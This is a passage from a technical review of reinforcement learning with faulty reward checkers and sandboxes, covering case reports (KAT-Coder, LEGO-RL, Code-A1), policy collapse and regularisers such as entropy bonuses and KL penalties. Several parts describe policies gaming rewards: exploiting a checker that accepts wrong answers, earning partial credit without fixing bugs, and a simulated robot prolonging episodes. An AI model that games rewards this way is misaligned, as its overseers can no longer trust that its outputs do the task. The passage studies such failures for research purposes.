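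Audits can take less work if they target the checker's usual mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. It improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. TinyV helps with false negatives but can't catch wrong answers that the checker accepts.

If a model can learn what makes a faulty checker pass wrong answers, training may need frequent checks by a trusted one. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a lasting plateau became only a delay in learning when a trusted checker was used on every tenth step. Preventing collapse required a trusted checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the feature that the faulty checker had wrongly rewarded.

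## Reports from training runs whose simulator or sandbox failed

Researchers choose the error rate in a controlled experiment, but engineers running real training don't know it and may not suspect the sandbox at all. When early runs of the coding model KAT-Coder crashed or barely improved, its developers first blamed the learning algorithm. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, they spent considerable effort tuning settings and trying new variants before an audit traced many of the failures to the sandbox.

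The timeouts came from nearly full disks. The machines stored many large container images, so disk use peaked at about 95% and the clean-up process ran almost continuously, which slowed the sandboxes. Deleting images earlier brought disk use down to about 60% and cut invalid attempts from 6–7% to below 1%. A separate bug let the sandbox's start-up script override settings that some verifiers read. This effectively flipped the reward on about 6–7% of samples, and fixing the bug brought that rate below 1% too. In the worst cases, a single fault left the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps.

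The rate of sandbox errors fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapses became roughly ten times rarer. Random errors would not explain such a large improvement. If a sandbox flips 6.5% of verdicts at random, J is still 0.87, which should slow learning a little but not destroy the policy. Real faults may do more harm because, like wrong answer labels, they can recur every time the same task comes up.

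The other explanation is that the developers changed more than the sandbox. For example, they stopped converting the agent's text back into tokens before training, a step that had altered about 40% of samples in tasks of around 200 turns. They report no pair of runs that differ only in the sandbox, and they don't describe what the collapsed policies did in their account of the repairs. Like this one, most case reports can show that a fault existed and how common it was, but not how much of the later improvement came from fixing it.

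### Small failure rates over many tests

A program usually has to pass every test to earn its reward. If each test fails at random with probability e, for reasons unrelated to the program, a correct program passes all n tests with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

| Failure rate per test | 10 tests | 50 tests | 150 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 86.1% |
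| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 22.1% |

A checker could realistically run 150 tests on each program, since Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) generated that many candidate tests per programming problem, before filtering, in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. If each test wrongly failed 0.1% of the time, the checker would reject 14% of correct programs. A GRPO group of eight correct programs should produce no update, but 70% of such groups would contain at least one false failure.

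The formula assumes that tests fail independently. If an overloaded machine makes many tests fail together, fewer correct programs fail at the same average rate. A trainer can also allow a few failures. With 150 tests and a 0.1% failure rate, allowing one failed test raises the pass rate of correct programs from 86% to 99%, but it also lets through a program with a real bug that only one test catches. Chambon and colleagues allow only a less risky kind of failure. A program can pass their correctness check if it times out on the large tests that measure speed, but not if it gives a wrong answer.

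The models were being trained to write fast programs, so the sandbox could also corrupt the reward without any test failing. Rerunning unchanged programs on the machines that were also doing the training moved their speed ranking against human solutions by 41.2 percentage points on average. Strong and weak solutions differed by only about 47 points on the ranking measure that was eventually chosen. The original tests contributed to this because they took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change the ranking.

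Chambon and colleagues created larger inputs and ran the tests on separate, isolated machines. The chosen ranking then varied by about 3 points across repeated measurements. They also redesigned the reward and adapted GRPO. After these changes, 30.9% of a 32-billion-parameter model's programs were both correct and fast enough to rank in the top 30% of human solutions, compared with 13.7% after ordinary training on correctness. More reliable timing was probably necessary for this gain, but the figures don't show how much it contributed.

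### Discarding, reporting and retrying

*ClawGym II* drops sandbox failures before it computes the advantages. It also discards attempts in which the record of model calls splits into too many branches. Such branching usually means that the model is repeating itself or failing to generate a valid response, so discarding these attempts can prevent the model from being penalised for its own mistakes.

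Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, likewise exclude infrastructure failures. If a software repository doesn't build completely, their system reports a set-up failure instead of a reward of zero. They trained the same model with three harnesses, the programs that manage a coding agent's prompts and tools. The share of excluded attempts was 2.4% with OpenHands SDK, 6.4% with OpenCode and 7.1% with Claude Code, although all three used the same sandbox system. Timeouts were the main cause with Claude Code and set-up failures with OpenCode. An attempt that reaches its limit on turns or tokens keeps its verdict, because the model is responsible for reaching that limit.

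Du and colleagues also report a rare measurement of the effect of counting failures as zeros. In one comparison of four runs, the evaluation scored a task as zero if the harness failed. All four runs started from the same model, but their first evaluations differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. When the researchers counted only the tasks that had run, the gap shrank to 0.8 points. The correction changed individual scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points.

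*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write code and another to write tests that expose its bugs. If the sandbox fails, the system waits 60 seconds and tries again, up to five attempts in total. If all five fail, it records zero. Retrying works well for brief faults. If each attempt failed independently 16% of the time, all five would fail only about once in 10,000 cases. But retrying doesn't help if the same file is missing every time.

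Wang and colleagues consider the final zero safe because all the samples in a group share it, which makes their advantages zero. But this is true only if every sample in the group ends up with zero. Suppose that three attempts in a group of eight crash:

| The other five attempts | Advantages if crashes score 0 | Advantages if crashes are left out |
|---|---|---|
| All fail | 0 for every attempt | 0 for every attempt |
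| One passes, four fail | Pass +2.65, failures and crashes −0.38 | Pass +2.00, failures −0.50 |
| All pass | Passes +0.77, crashes −1.29 | 0 for every attempt |

In the last row, the model may have solved the problem in all eight attempts, but training makes three of its solutions less likely.

Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by combining a training step's sandbox requests into one, so that a lasting failure affects whole groups. However, one program's infinite loop could then keep later programs from getting results. Their evaluation script prevents this by giving each program its own time limit, but the training script they print has no such limit.

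Discarding, reporting and retrying all depend on the sandbox signalling an error. None would have caught the KAT-Coder bug that flipped rewards, because the verifiers finished normally. When Du and colleagues audited graders before training, they found a similar silent fault in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected. The grading script itself applied the reference solution, so the reward no longer depended on what the agent had done.

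### A software-repair run with almost no successes

A policy can also collapse when the tests work but the model almost never passes them. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes such a run in chapter 64. A 14-billion-parameter model had to fix real bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from GitHub repositories, and received a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed and 0 otherwise. Verma trained it on about 280 tasks with plain GRPO, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and the outputs shrank to about four tokens.

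Verma argues that the model switched to short, safe outputs because it couldn't reach any successes. That can't be the whole explanation, because a short failure gets no more reward than a long one, and a group in which every output fails produces no update. The reward also rose before the collapse, so some groups must have contained outputs with different rewards. A few lucky passes with large advantages may have driven the change, and so may clipping with equal upper and lower limits. GRPO's averaging over the tokens of each output may also have contributed, because it gives every token in a short pass more weight than a token in a long one. Verma identified a length bias of this kind two versions later.

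| Run | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | Plain GRPO with a pass/fail reward | Entropy collapsed within 30 steps |
| SW2 | Added Clip-Cov and a KL penalty | Survived, with oscillations that died down |
| SW3 | Strengthened both, adjusted the learning rate | Stable entropy, falling reward |
| SW4 | Changed the averaging over tokens, added partial credit | Stable reward at first, then overfitting |
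| SW5 | Used 280–300 tasks and a constant learning rate | Collapsed at steps 18–22 |
| SW6 | Lower, gradually falling learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov, at most ten turns | Stable for 146 steps, but no learning |

Verma presents this as a series of single changes, but most versions changed several settings and the table reports only one run of each, so we can't tell which change stopped the collapse. The results do show that training can be stable without the model improving. By the end of SW6, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the average reward had fallen from 0.196 to 0.181.

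The partial credit gave GRPO differences in reward to learn from, but it rewarded output length, the number of commands and the presence of code changes, so the model could earn more reward without fixing the bug.

### What dynamic sampling can and can't repair

DAPO's dynamic sampling drops every group whose outputs all pass or all fail, then samples more prompts until the batch is full. The dropped groups have no differences in reward, so they would not have affected the reward-driven update anyway. Replacing them keeps the number of informative groups similar across updates but requires generating more outputs.

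In Du and colleagues' run with OpenHands SDK, the share of groups whose attempts all received the same reward rose from 44.7% in the first epoch to 51.4% in the last, mainly because the model had mastered more tasks. Replacing those groups would roughly double the number of attempts per batch.

If the oracle fails every output, dynamic sampling discards every group, and the training program either samples forever or stops. If an outage begins halfway through a group, four correct programs might pass before it and four might crash after it starts. The filter then wrongly keeps the group because its results are mixed.

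The filter doesn't remove false passes either. Before Du and colleagues screened their pool of tasks for difficulty, a model failed all four tries on 72.7% of the tasks and passed all four on 13.4%. If these shares also held for groups of eight and the checker accepted 1% of wrong answers, about 29% of the groups that passed the filter would be mixed only because of a false pass. Those groups would supply the same share of the non-zero updates without the filter, so dynamic sampling doesn't create the problem, but it amplifies the errors along with the real signal.

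Dynamic sampling can also hide a broken task. If a repository never builds and the script gives every attempt zero reward, the filter silently drops the group each time. A trainer who logs how often each task is dropped might notice the problem.

Du and colleagues instead chose tasks before training, keeping those that a model solved in one to three of four tries. With pools of equal size, training on the selected tasks brought the average solve rate on validation tasks to 67.1%, while a run on unscreened tasks ended with the same solve rate it started with. The comparison used only one run per pool. A fixed selection also goes out of date as the model improves, so the share of equal-reward groups rose again.

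### Was it the sandbox or the policy?

A drop in reward looks much the same whether the sandbox has failed or the policy has got worse. Du and colleagues report a run in which the validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150, but only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the verifier. If the other attempts counted as zero, an unchanged policy would have scored about 0.19, so the missing verdicts would explain most of the drop. They traced the missing verdicts to a task setup fault.

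In another run, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the software that read the model's tool calls was incompatible with their format. Attempts in a third run also ended up lasting about one turn, but there the policy had collapsed, and the model had stopped calling its tools and was writing the commands as ordinary text. Its training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 steps, while set-up failures never exceeded 1.6% of attempts from step 17 onwards.

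Entropy rose from 0.134 to 0.230 during this collapse, whereas in Verma's run it fell almost to zero. A monitor that checks only for falling entropy would have missed this one. The average number of turns and the share of mixed groups were better warning signs. Two of the last three steps had no mixed groups, so only the KL penalty was still acting on the policy.

The cause of the collapse is uncertain. The token probabilities the training software calculated also stopped matching those recorded during generation, but Du and colleagues can't tell whether this mismatch contributed to the collapse or resulted from it.

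### Molecule generators

Chemists use policy-gradient methods to design molecules, with a property calculation or a neural network as the oracle that scores them. One widely used program, REINVENT, writes molecules as strings of text. It adjusts the log-probability of each sampled molecule toward a target equal to the molecule's log-probability under a pretrained model plus a multiple of its score. If the oracle fails and gives every molecule the same score, the score's effect on the updates averages out and only the pull toward the pretrained model remains. Such a failure should therefore tend to undo REINVENT's training. Plain REINFORCE has no term that pulls the policy back toward the pretrained model.

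Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Budgeted Molecular Optimization with Short-Term Graph Memory*, saw REINVENT collapse even though the oracle was working. They allowed 10,000 oracle calls per run and used a second neural network to choose which half of each batch to send to the oracle. When this network always picked the molecules it rated highest, three of six runs stalled, after 600, 2,100 and 9,800 calls. The policy had begun to repeat the same molecules, and because the program had already stored their scores, it made no new oracle calls.

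The chosen molecules were also REINVENT's training batch, which was therefore no longer a fair sample from the policy, so each update also pulled the policy toward the kinds of molecules the filter selected. When Yang and colleagues selected molecules at random, with higher-rated ones more likely to be chosen, all six runs used their full budget. A genetic algorithm completed its runs even with the strict filter, probably because its fixed mutation rules kept adding variety. Comparing the two selection rules isolates the cause better than most case reports do, because the six oracles stayed the same and only the rule changed, although there were few runs.

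An inaccurate oracle causes a different kind of failure. *Automated patent extraction powers generative modeling in focused chemical spaces* (Subramanian, Greenman and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to generate molecules that absorb low-energy light. The exact calculation was too slow, so the researchers rewarded REINVENT with a neural network's prediction. Training settled on molecules that scored well but were physically implausible. In a separate task, where the oracle computed similarity to a known drug exactly and quickly, REINVENT improved as intended.

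A trainer could block such false high scores by giving zero to any molecule whose predicted score is too uncertain. But if most new molecules are unlike the predictor's training data, the reward would be nearly constant. If 5% of samples have predictions certain enough to use, a batch of 64 contains only about three informative scores, and a good but unusual molecule gets the same zero as an impossible one. Subramanian and colleagues found it more effective to generate molecules without optimising the policy and filter them afterwards, which keeps the predictor's errors out of training.

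### Circuit design with gated rewards

Circuit simulators can return a misleading score even when they run correctly. An amplifier that doesn't amplify uses very little power, so a reward that adds up separate scores could favour a dead circuit. *SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving a circuit without positive gain no credit for power, bandwidth or phase margin (a measure of stability). A circuit whose frequency response has a peak of more than 6 decibels also loses credit for gain, bandwidth and phase margin.

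The gates remove false rewards, but they also give many bad circuits the same low score, so a model that starts with no working designs would get little guidance from those scores. Xu and colleagues therefore first trained their 4-billion-parameter model on useful design steps from a larger model. During reinforcement learning, the simulator scores several candidate changes at every turn, and the program continues from a valid circuit if there is one. A version of GRPO that scored only the end of each attempt was unstable in their experiments.

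They keep groups in which every circuit succeeds, which DAPO would drop. A successful circuit scores between 1 and 1.5, depending on how far it exceeds its targets, so the model can still learn which designs have more room for error. However, if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation, the division also magnifies small numerical errors in the simulator.

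## Tests of entropy bonuses and KL constraints

Trainers can't repair every fault in an oracle, but they can add an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, which can keep the policy from becoming nearly certain. Neither term contains any information about which actions are good.

### Where each remedy sends the policy

With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises

Σ π(a) × r(a) − β × Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

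where r(a) is the average reward that the oracle records for action a. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another no longer helps, so r(a) − β × log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) has the same value for every action. Solving for π gives

π(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With an entropy bonus of strength α instead, the optimum is exp(r(a)/α) / Z, which is what a KL penalty would give if the reference were an even split.

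If the oracle returns the same value for every action, the exponential factor in the optimal policy cancels. The optimal policy is then the reference policy with a KL term and uniform over actions with an entropy bonus.

When crashes change the ranking of the designs, an entropy bonus or a KL constraint keeps the policy spread out, but the policy still ranks the designs in the wrong order. The next table uses the three earlier designs whose crashes score −1, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.2.

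| Design | True score | Optimum under true scores | Average recorded reward | Optimum under recorded rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 87% | −0.20 | 2% |
| B | 0.6 | 12% | 0.52 | 81% |
| C | 0.2 | 2% | 0.20 | 16% |

The policy trained on recorded rewards has the higher entropy, 0.55 against 0.44, but its average true score is 0.54 instead of 0.94. No value of β would raise that score to 0.6, the score of an even split, because the average true score equals 0.6 + 0.4 × (probability of A − probability of C) and A always ends up less likely than C.

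A reference policy that already favours A could help, but with β = 0.2 it would have to make A 37 times as likely as B for A to stay ahead.

Randomly flipping verdicts multiplies the difference in expected reward between right and wrong outputs by J, which changes the optimal policy as much as raising β to β/J. If the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time and β is 0.2, the optimal policy solves it 94% of the time with a perfect checker, 58% with J = 0.5 and 15% with J = 0.1. Gupta and Joshi similarly argue that GRPO with a KL penalty settles at a level that depends on J, so more training won't necessarily close the gap with a perfect checker.

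A KL penalty helps when several outputs earn the same reward, because it keeps them in the proportions they had in the reference. The exponential factor is the same for all of them. In Moya and colleagues' example, which starts with 20% correct outputs and 30% hacks, unregularised training drives accuracy toward zero. With β = 0.2 and the starting policy as the reference, the optimal policy produces correct outputs 40% of the time.

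This protection depends on the rewards being almost exactly equal. If one output earns 0.01 more than another and β is 0.001, a common setting for language models, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first over the second by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. So the optimal policy for a KL-regularised objective can be nearly deterministic, even when the optimiser works correctly.

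### When only the regulariser acts

When every output in a GRPO group fails, only an entropy bonus or a KL penalty in the loss produces a gradient for that group. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, warn that such groups can destabilise training by increasing the relative weight of these terms. If 80% of groups have no reward differences and all outputs are equally long, including those groups makes the regulariser's weight relative to the reward five times as large. He, Liu and colleagues therefore leave them out of the batch.

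During a complete reward outage, a trainer who keeps the groups would train on the regulariser alone. The KL penalty would gradually undo what the model had learned, and the entropy bonus would flatten the policy.

In plain REINFORCE, the regulariser also has to counteract the random walk that a constant reward causes. With two actions, step size η, bonus strength α and a constant reward of c above the baseline, the small-step calculation now gives a long-run time near each logit θ proportional to

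exp(−αθ² / (ηc²)) / (p(1 − p)).

The exponential makes the density's integral finite, so the policy keeps returning to the middle instead of spending almost all its time near certainty. However, the even split is the most common value of θ only if the bonus weight α is above ηc²/4, which is 0.025 for η = 0.1 and c = ±1. At α = 0.2, both actions stay above 10% almost all the time. At α = 0.01, one action has a probability of at least 99% about half the time.

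An entropy bonus is also better at preventing near-certainty than at reversing it. Its gradient for the two-action policy is −θp(1 − p), which shrinks toward zero as the policy approaches certainty. With a step size of 0.1 and α = 0.2, the bonus alone needs about 1,300 updates to lower an action's probability from 99% to 90%, and about 8,700 if it starts at 99.9%.

### Entropy bonuses in small problems

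Early tests used reward signals that worked correctly. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2019) placed a small reward and a larger one in two corners of a five-by-five grid. The gradient was computed exactly, which ruled out sampling noise as a cause of failure. About 25% of the random starting policies still ended up at the smaller reward. With an entropy bonus that decreased during training, none did.

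The objective was almost flat around the inferior policy, and worse policies lay between that policy and the better one. With the entropy bonus, many small changes to the inferior policy improved the objective. In simulated walking tasks, policies with more randomness sometimes learned faster, depending on the task. The bonus helped in the grid because there was a larger reward to find, which is not the case when a simulator fails every design.

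In tasks with several steps, an entropy bonus can also change the program's goal. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) studied soft actor-critic, a method that adds the policy's entropy to the reward at every step. In the paper's simplest task, the program moves along a row of five positions and loses 0.05 in reward per step until it reaches the end. A policy that chooses evenly from the task's continuous range of actions has an entropy of about 0.7. With a weight of 0.2, the bonus adds 0.14 per step, so each extra step gains a net 0.09 and the program earns the most by never finishing.

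Yu and colleagues call this reward inflation. The program made hardly any progress with a fixed weight on the entropy reward. When the weight was adjustable, the program eventually succeeded every time but needed more training. A simulated walking robot exploited a similar loophole by doing the splits on the ground, which prolonged the episode and collected more entropy reward.

Two changes largely solved the problem. One subtracts the running average of the entropy reward, and the other keeps entropy out of the reward and uses it only in the policy update. The second worked best on the harder walking task.

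Reward inflation also makes the sign of a constant failure value matter. If the recorded reward is 0 at every step of an outage, the program in the row still gains 0.14 per step by continuing. If the recorded reward is −1, it loses 0.86 per step and does best by finishing quickly. Language-model trainers usually avoid this problem by including the bonus in each token's loss.

### Fixed bonuses in language models

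He and colleagues and Cui and colleagues each tried several fixed strengths and got different results.

| Bonus strength | Entropy in He and colleagues' runs | Entropy in Cui and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | Fell toward zero | Hardly affected by the bonus |
| 0.0005 | Eventually rose sharply | Not tested |
| 0.001 | Eventually rose sharply | Hardly affected by the bonus |
| 0.005 | Eventually rose sharply | Stable |
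| 0.01 | Eventually rose sharply | Rose sharply |

In He and colleagues' runs, the model collapsed after the sharp rises. Cui and colleagues' stable setting was no more accurate than their other runs. The right strength also depends on the data. When He and colleagues kept the strength at 0.001 and changed only the math problems, entropy rose steadily instead of falling.

The size of the vocabulary may explain part of this sensitivity. Suppose that one token out of 150,000 earns 1 more than every other token. At the entropy-bonus optimum, this token has a probability of 91% if α is 0.07 but only 13% if α is 0.1. The change happens near

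α = reward gap / log(150,000) ≈ reward gap / 11.9.

If the choice of one token changes the expected reward by 0.01, the threshold is about 0.0008, within the range of strengths in the table. With a constant reward the gap is zero, so any positive bonus eventually spreads the policy over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense. A KL penalty avoids this because the reference policy gives those tokens almost no probability.

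A small entropy bonus can improve a model's calibration, which accuracy doesn't measure. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made their model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap in confidence between them. Bonuses of 0.001 and 0.002 reduced this overconfidence, while a negative bonus made it worse. Better calibration makes doubtful answers a little easier to spot, but the bonus can't correct a wrong verdict.

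### Adjusting the bonus during training

To avoid choosing the entropy bonus's strength in advance, He and colleagues set a target entropy of 0.2. At each step, they adjust the strength by 0.005, raising it if entropy is below the target and lowering it if entropy is above. The bonus applies only while entropy is at or below the target.

Twenty steps with entropy below the target are enough to raise the bonus's strength from zero to 0.1, ten times the highest fixed value in the table. Switching the bonus off when entropy is above the target prevents the same explosions. In a run with four updates per batch, the method prevented entropy collapse and improved test accuracy, but entropy remained unstable. He and colleagues recommend the method only for one or two updates per batch.

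Jin and colleagues used the same kind of controller in the run that gained accuracy without losing entropy. The controller does not measure whether the reward is correct, so it would hold entropy at the same target even if the checker accepted only wrong answers.

Petrenko and colleagues changed the advantages instead of adding a separate term. One version of their method, REPO-R, gives each token the advantage

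A − ζ × |A| × (log π(token) − average log π),

where the average is over the policy's choices at that position. With ζ = 0.05, a token whose log-probability is 3 below average gets an advantage of 1.15 instead of 1 in a successful output, and −0.85 instead of −1 in a failed one. Training thus reinforces rare tokens more strongly and penalises them less. The method doubles ζ when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is above.

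Unlike an ordinary entropy bonus, this term is zero when the advantage is zero, so an all-fail group has no effect on the policy. But the rare tokens in a wrongly accepted output get the same extra reinforcement as those in a correct one.

REPO-R scored higher than GRPO on the AppWorld agent benchmark and on AIME mathematics problems. Petrenko and colleagues also took models trained on one of these tasks and trained them further on the other. The GRPO models had lost most of their entropy and learned the second task poorly, while the REPO-R models kept learning. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a case where a policy collapses during a reward outage and then receives useful rewards again, although the first task's rewards were correct.

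### Changing the clipping limits

The upper clipping limit tends to lower entropy, so some trainers raise it, which is called clip-higher. Jin and colleagues compared clip-higher with three other changes to the usual limits of 0.2.

| Clipping limits | Entropy compared with the usual limits |
|---|---|
| Upper limit 0.28 | Rose during training |
| No clipping | Fell, but stayed higher |
| Lower limit 0.12 | Fell, but stayed higher |
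| Lower limit 0.28 | Fell further |

With more updates per batch, entropy fell faster under the usual limits and rose faster under the higher upper limit.

A suitable upper limit also slowed the loss of entropy and improved test results in experiments by He and colleagues. In Cui and colleagues' runs, clip-higher improved accuracy at first, but training later became unstable and accuracy declined. Petrenko and colleagues saw entropy rise uncontrollably in some runs of DAPO, which uses an upper limit of 0.28. Their alternative, ADAPO, adjusts the upper limit between 0.20 and 0.32 in steps of about 5%, depending on whether entropy is below or above its starting level. ADAPO scored higher than DAPO.

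Verma went through a similar sequence with an agent that searches for information. Entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the second and third. Raising the upper clipping limit wasn't enough in the fourth. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and its entropy oscillated less over time.

Park and colleagues showed that clipping limits affect entropy even when a coin flip determines the reward. A stable entropy curve after changing these limits is therefore not evidence that the reward oracle works.

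### Restraining a few tokens

Clip-Cov and a related method, KL-Cov, come from Cui and colleagues' covariance rule. For each token, they calculate

(log π − batch average of log π) × (advantage − batch average of advantage).

A high value means the update is likely to lower entropy. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, more than a thousand times the overall average. Cui and colleagues therefore expected restraining very few tokens to be enough.

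Clip-Cov randomly removes some tokens with values between 1 and 5 from the update, up to 0.02% of all tokens. KL-Cov picks the tokens with the highest values (0.2% of all tokens for the 7B model and 0.02% for the 32B model) and penalises their divergence from the policy that generated the batch.

| Method | Average over seven mathematics benchmarks, 7B | Average, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
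| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high. But Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy they maintained and the model's accuracy, so the table doesn't support raising entropy as far as possible.

These runs used correct verdicts. The researchers removed every group whose outputs all passed or all failed, so neither method would do anything during a complete outage. With wrong verdicts, both methods would restrain tokens based on their probability and advantage, whether or not the reward was correct.

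### A limit on each step is not an anchor

KL-Cov measures divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, whereas an ordinary KL penalty measures it from a fixed reference. Because its reference moves with the policy, KL-Cov limits only how fast the policy changes.

Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every token's probability stays within the clipping limits, one batch leaves the entropy at a given position between (1 − ε_low) and (1 + ε_high) times its old value. The lower bound holds because the new policy is then a mixture of the old one, with weight 1 − ε_low, and some other distribution. A mixture's entropy is at least the weighted average of its components' entropies.

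With limits of 0.2, 10 batches could still reduce entropy to 11% of its starting value, and 20 batches to about 1%. In practice, clipping gives a weaker guarantee, because updates to other tokens can push a token's probability past the limit.

A per-step KL limit still helps with short disturbances. In plain REINFORCE, it slows the policy's random walk during a reward outage. If a running-average baseline has fallen too low by the end of the outage, the limit also slows the committal updates that follow. Unlike a KL constraint to a fixed reference policy, it doesn't pull the policy back afterwards.

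Using each batch for only one update may prevent entropy collapse better than an entropy bonus or a KL constraint. He et al. trained a 7B model without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. With one update per batch, entropy declined gradually and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems reached 69.2%. With two or four updates, entropy soon became very small and accuracy stopped improving consistently. Quadrupling the number of prompts in each batch while still making four updates didn't prevent the collapse.

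Petrenko and colleagues found the same pattern. GRPO, which reused its data, lost nearly 90% of its entropy, while RLOO, which made one pass over fresh data, lost much less. Their best model on AppWorld was also trained with RLOO, using more precise number formats and no entropy control. It solved 79% of the normal test tasks and 71% of the hard ones.

### KL penalties in language models

Cui and colleagues tested several strengths of KL penalty to a fixed reference and found that the penalty stabilised entropy, but accuracy was lower than without it.

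He and colleagues show how this can happen. They first trained a model with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) and outputs of up to 8,000 tokens. They then raised the limit to 16,000 tokens and continued training from that model, once with the penalty and once without. The reference was still the original model. With the penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference quickly fell toward zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved little. They trained all their released models without the penalty.

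The KL penalty had a large effect even at β = 0.001 because it adds up over tokens. If an output has 10,000 tokens and the average divergence is 0.1 per token, the total penalty is 1, which equals the reward for a correct answer. The optimum for this β still allows a policy to move very far from the reference if that earns reward, but a network that changes many tokens unnecessarily while learning to solve a problem is penalized for all of them.

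The formula that GRPO uses to estimate the penalty may also matter. For each sampled token, it adds

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

to the loss. With fresh samples, the average gradient of this expression is that of the KL divergence with the two policies in the opposite order, Σ π_ref × log(π_ref/π). This version pulls much harder on a nearly certain policy. In the two-action example with β = 0.2 and an even reference, bringing an action down from 99% to 90% takes about 260 updates on average instead of 1,300.

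The optimal probabilities also change but stay in the same order. For the three designs with crash penalties, they become 8%, 75% and 16% instead of 2%, 81% and 16%. With a constant reward, training still returns the policy to the reference.

Petrenko and colleagues note that earlier work also found that a KL penalty limits how much a policy can learn. In response, some trainers drop the penalty, some exempt certain tokens from it, and some periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. The optimum formula implies that if training reaches the optimum before each reset, k rounds with penalty strength β have the same result as one round with strength β/k.

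Resetting the reference therefore lets the policy keep improving if the rewards are right and keep getting worse if they are wrong. For the three designs, three rounds on the recorded rewards give B 99.2% and leave A with 0.002%. After an outage, a reset would also make any random drift part of the new reference. A trainer should check the oracle before each reset.

Noisy verdicts shrink the reward but not the KL penalty, so the penalty may account for part of the large accuracy losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. Confirming this would require runs that differ only in the KL coefficient β.

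### The prior in molecule generators

The reference can be more useful when the oracle measures only part of what the designer wants. Chemists call the reference the prior, and it is usually a model trained to write the text codes of known molecules. *ACEGEN* (Bou, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) separated the parts of REINVENT, a molecule generator that pulls its policy toward such a prior, and tested each version on 23 design tasks with five runs per task. In the table, experience replay means training again on high-scoring molecules from earlier in the run.

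| Method | Average score of the ten best molecules | Share of molecules that pass chemistry filters |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.64 | 62% |
| With a pull toward the prior | 0.64 | 67% |
| REINFORCE with replay | 0.69 | 62% |
| With replay and the pull | 0.68 | 66% |
| REINVENT (also penalises likely molecules) | 0.68 | 64% |
| REINVENT with settings tuned for score | 0.76 | 30% |

The pull toward the prior made the molecules somewhat more realistic while lowering their scores little or not at all. The tuned version, which relies less on the prior, scored highest, but fewer than a third of its molecules passed the filters. A KL penalty can limit this kind of error because the prior contains information about chemistry that the oracle lacks.

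The penalty on likely molecules serves a similar purpose to an entropy bonus. It increased variety when REINVENT combined it with the pull toward the prior, but learning collapsed completely when Bou and colleagues used it without that pull. This is likely because most strings of chemical symbols are not useful molecules, so spreading the policy out without guidance from the prior wastes most samples.

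Bou and colleagues also tried putting the chemistry filters into the oracle, which then gave 0 to any molecule that failed them. For REINVENT, this raised the share that passed from 64% to 81%. However, the average score of the ten best molecules that passed and differed enough from each other fell from 0.64 to 0.62, and it also fell for the other four methods compared. The researchers suggest that the zeros may have caused the drop, because a molecule that narrowly fails a filter gets the same reward as one that fails badly, whereas the prior still distinguishes between them.

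### Which failures the remedies reach

In the table, "fixed" means training favours the better outputs again, "softened" means the damage is smaller or slower, and "untouched" means the remedy doesn't address the fault. Most entries for the first three remedies are based on calculations, because nearly all the experiments on them used correct rewards.

| Failure | Entropy bonus | KL penalty to a fixed reference | Limit on each step | Remedy aimed at the fault |
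|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value for every output, plain REINFORCE | Softened if strong enough | Softened if strong enough | Softened: slower drift | Skipping failed runs stops the drift, but no learning takes place |
| Same value for every output, GRPO | Untouched: flattens the policy | Untouched: undoes earlier training | Untouched: no reward update to limit | Dropping the groups stops the regulariser from acting alone |
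| Crashes at the same rate for every output | Softened: less drift from noise | Softened: less drift from noise | Softened: smaller jumps | Fixed by discarding crashed runs |
| Crashes that make a worse action look better | Untouched | Untouched, unless the reference strongly favours the better action | Untouched | Fixed by discarding crashed runs, if the infrastructure is to blame |
| Coin-flip rewards | Softened: less drift | Softened: less drift | Mixed: clipping can add a drift of its own | Untouched until the trainer finds the fault |
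| Random wrong verdicts, J above zero | Untouched: can lower final accuracy | Untouched: can lower final accuracy | Softened: less noise per update | Softened by correcting for known error rates |
| Wrong verdicts that the policy can exploit | Softened only if few wrong outputs pass | Softened if the reference rarely produces them | Untouched: slower decline | Softened or fixed by audits, depending on how frequent they are |
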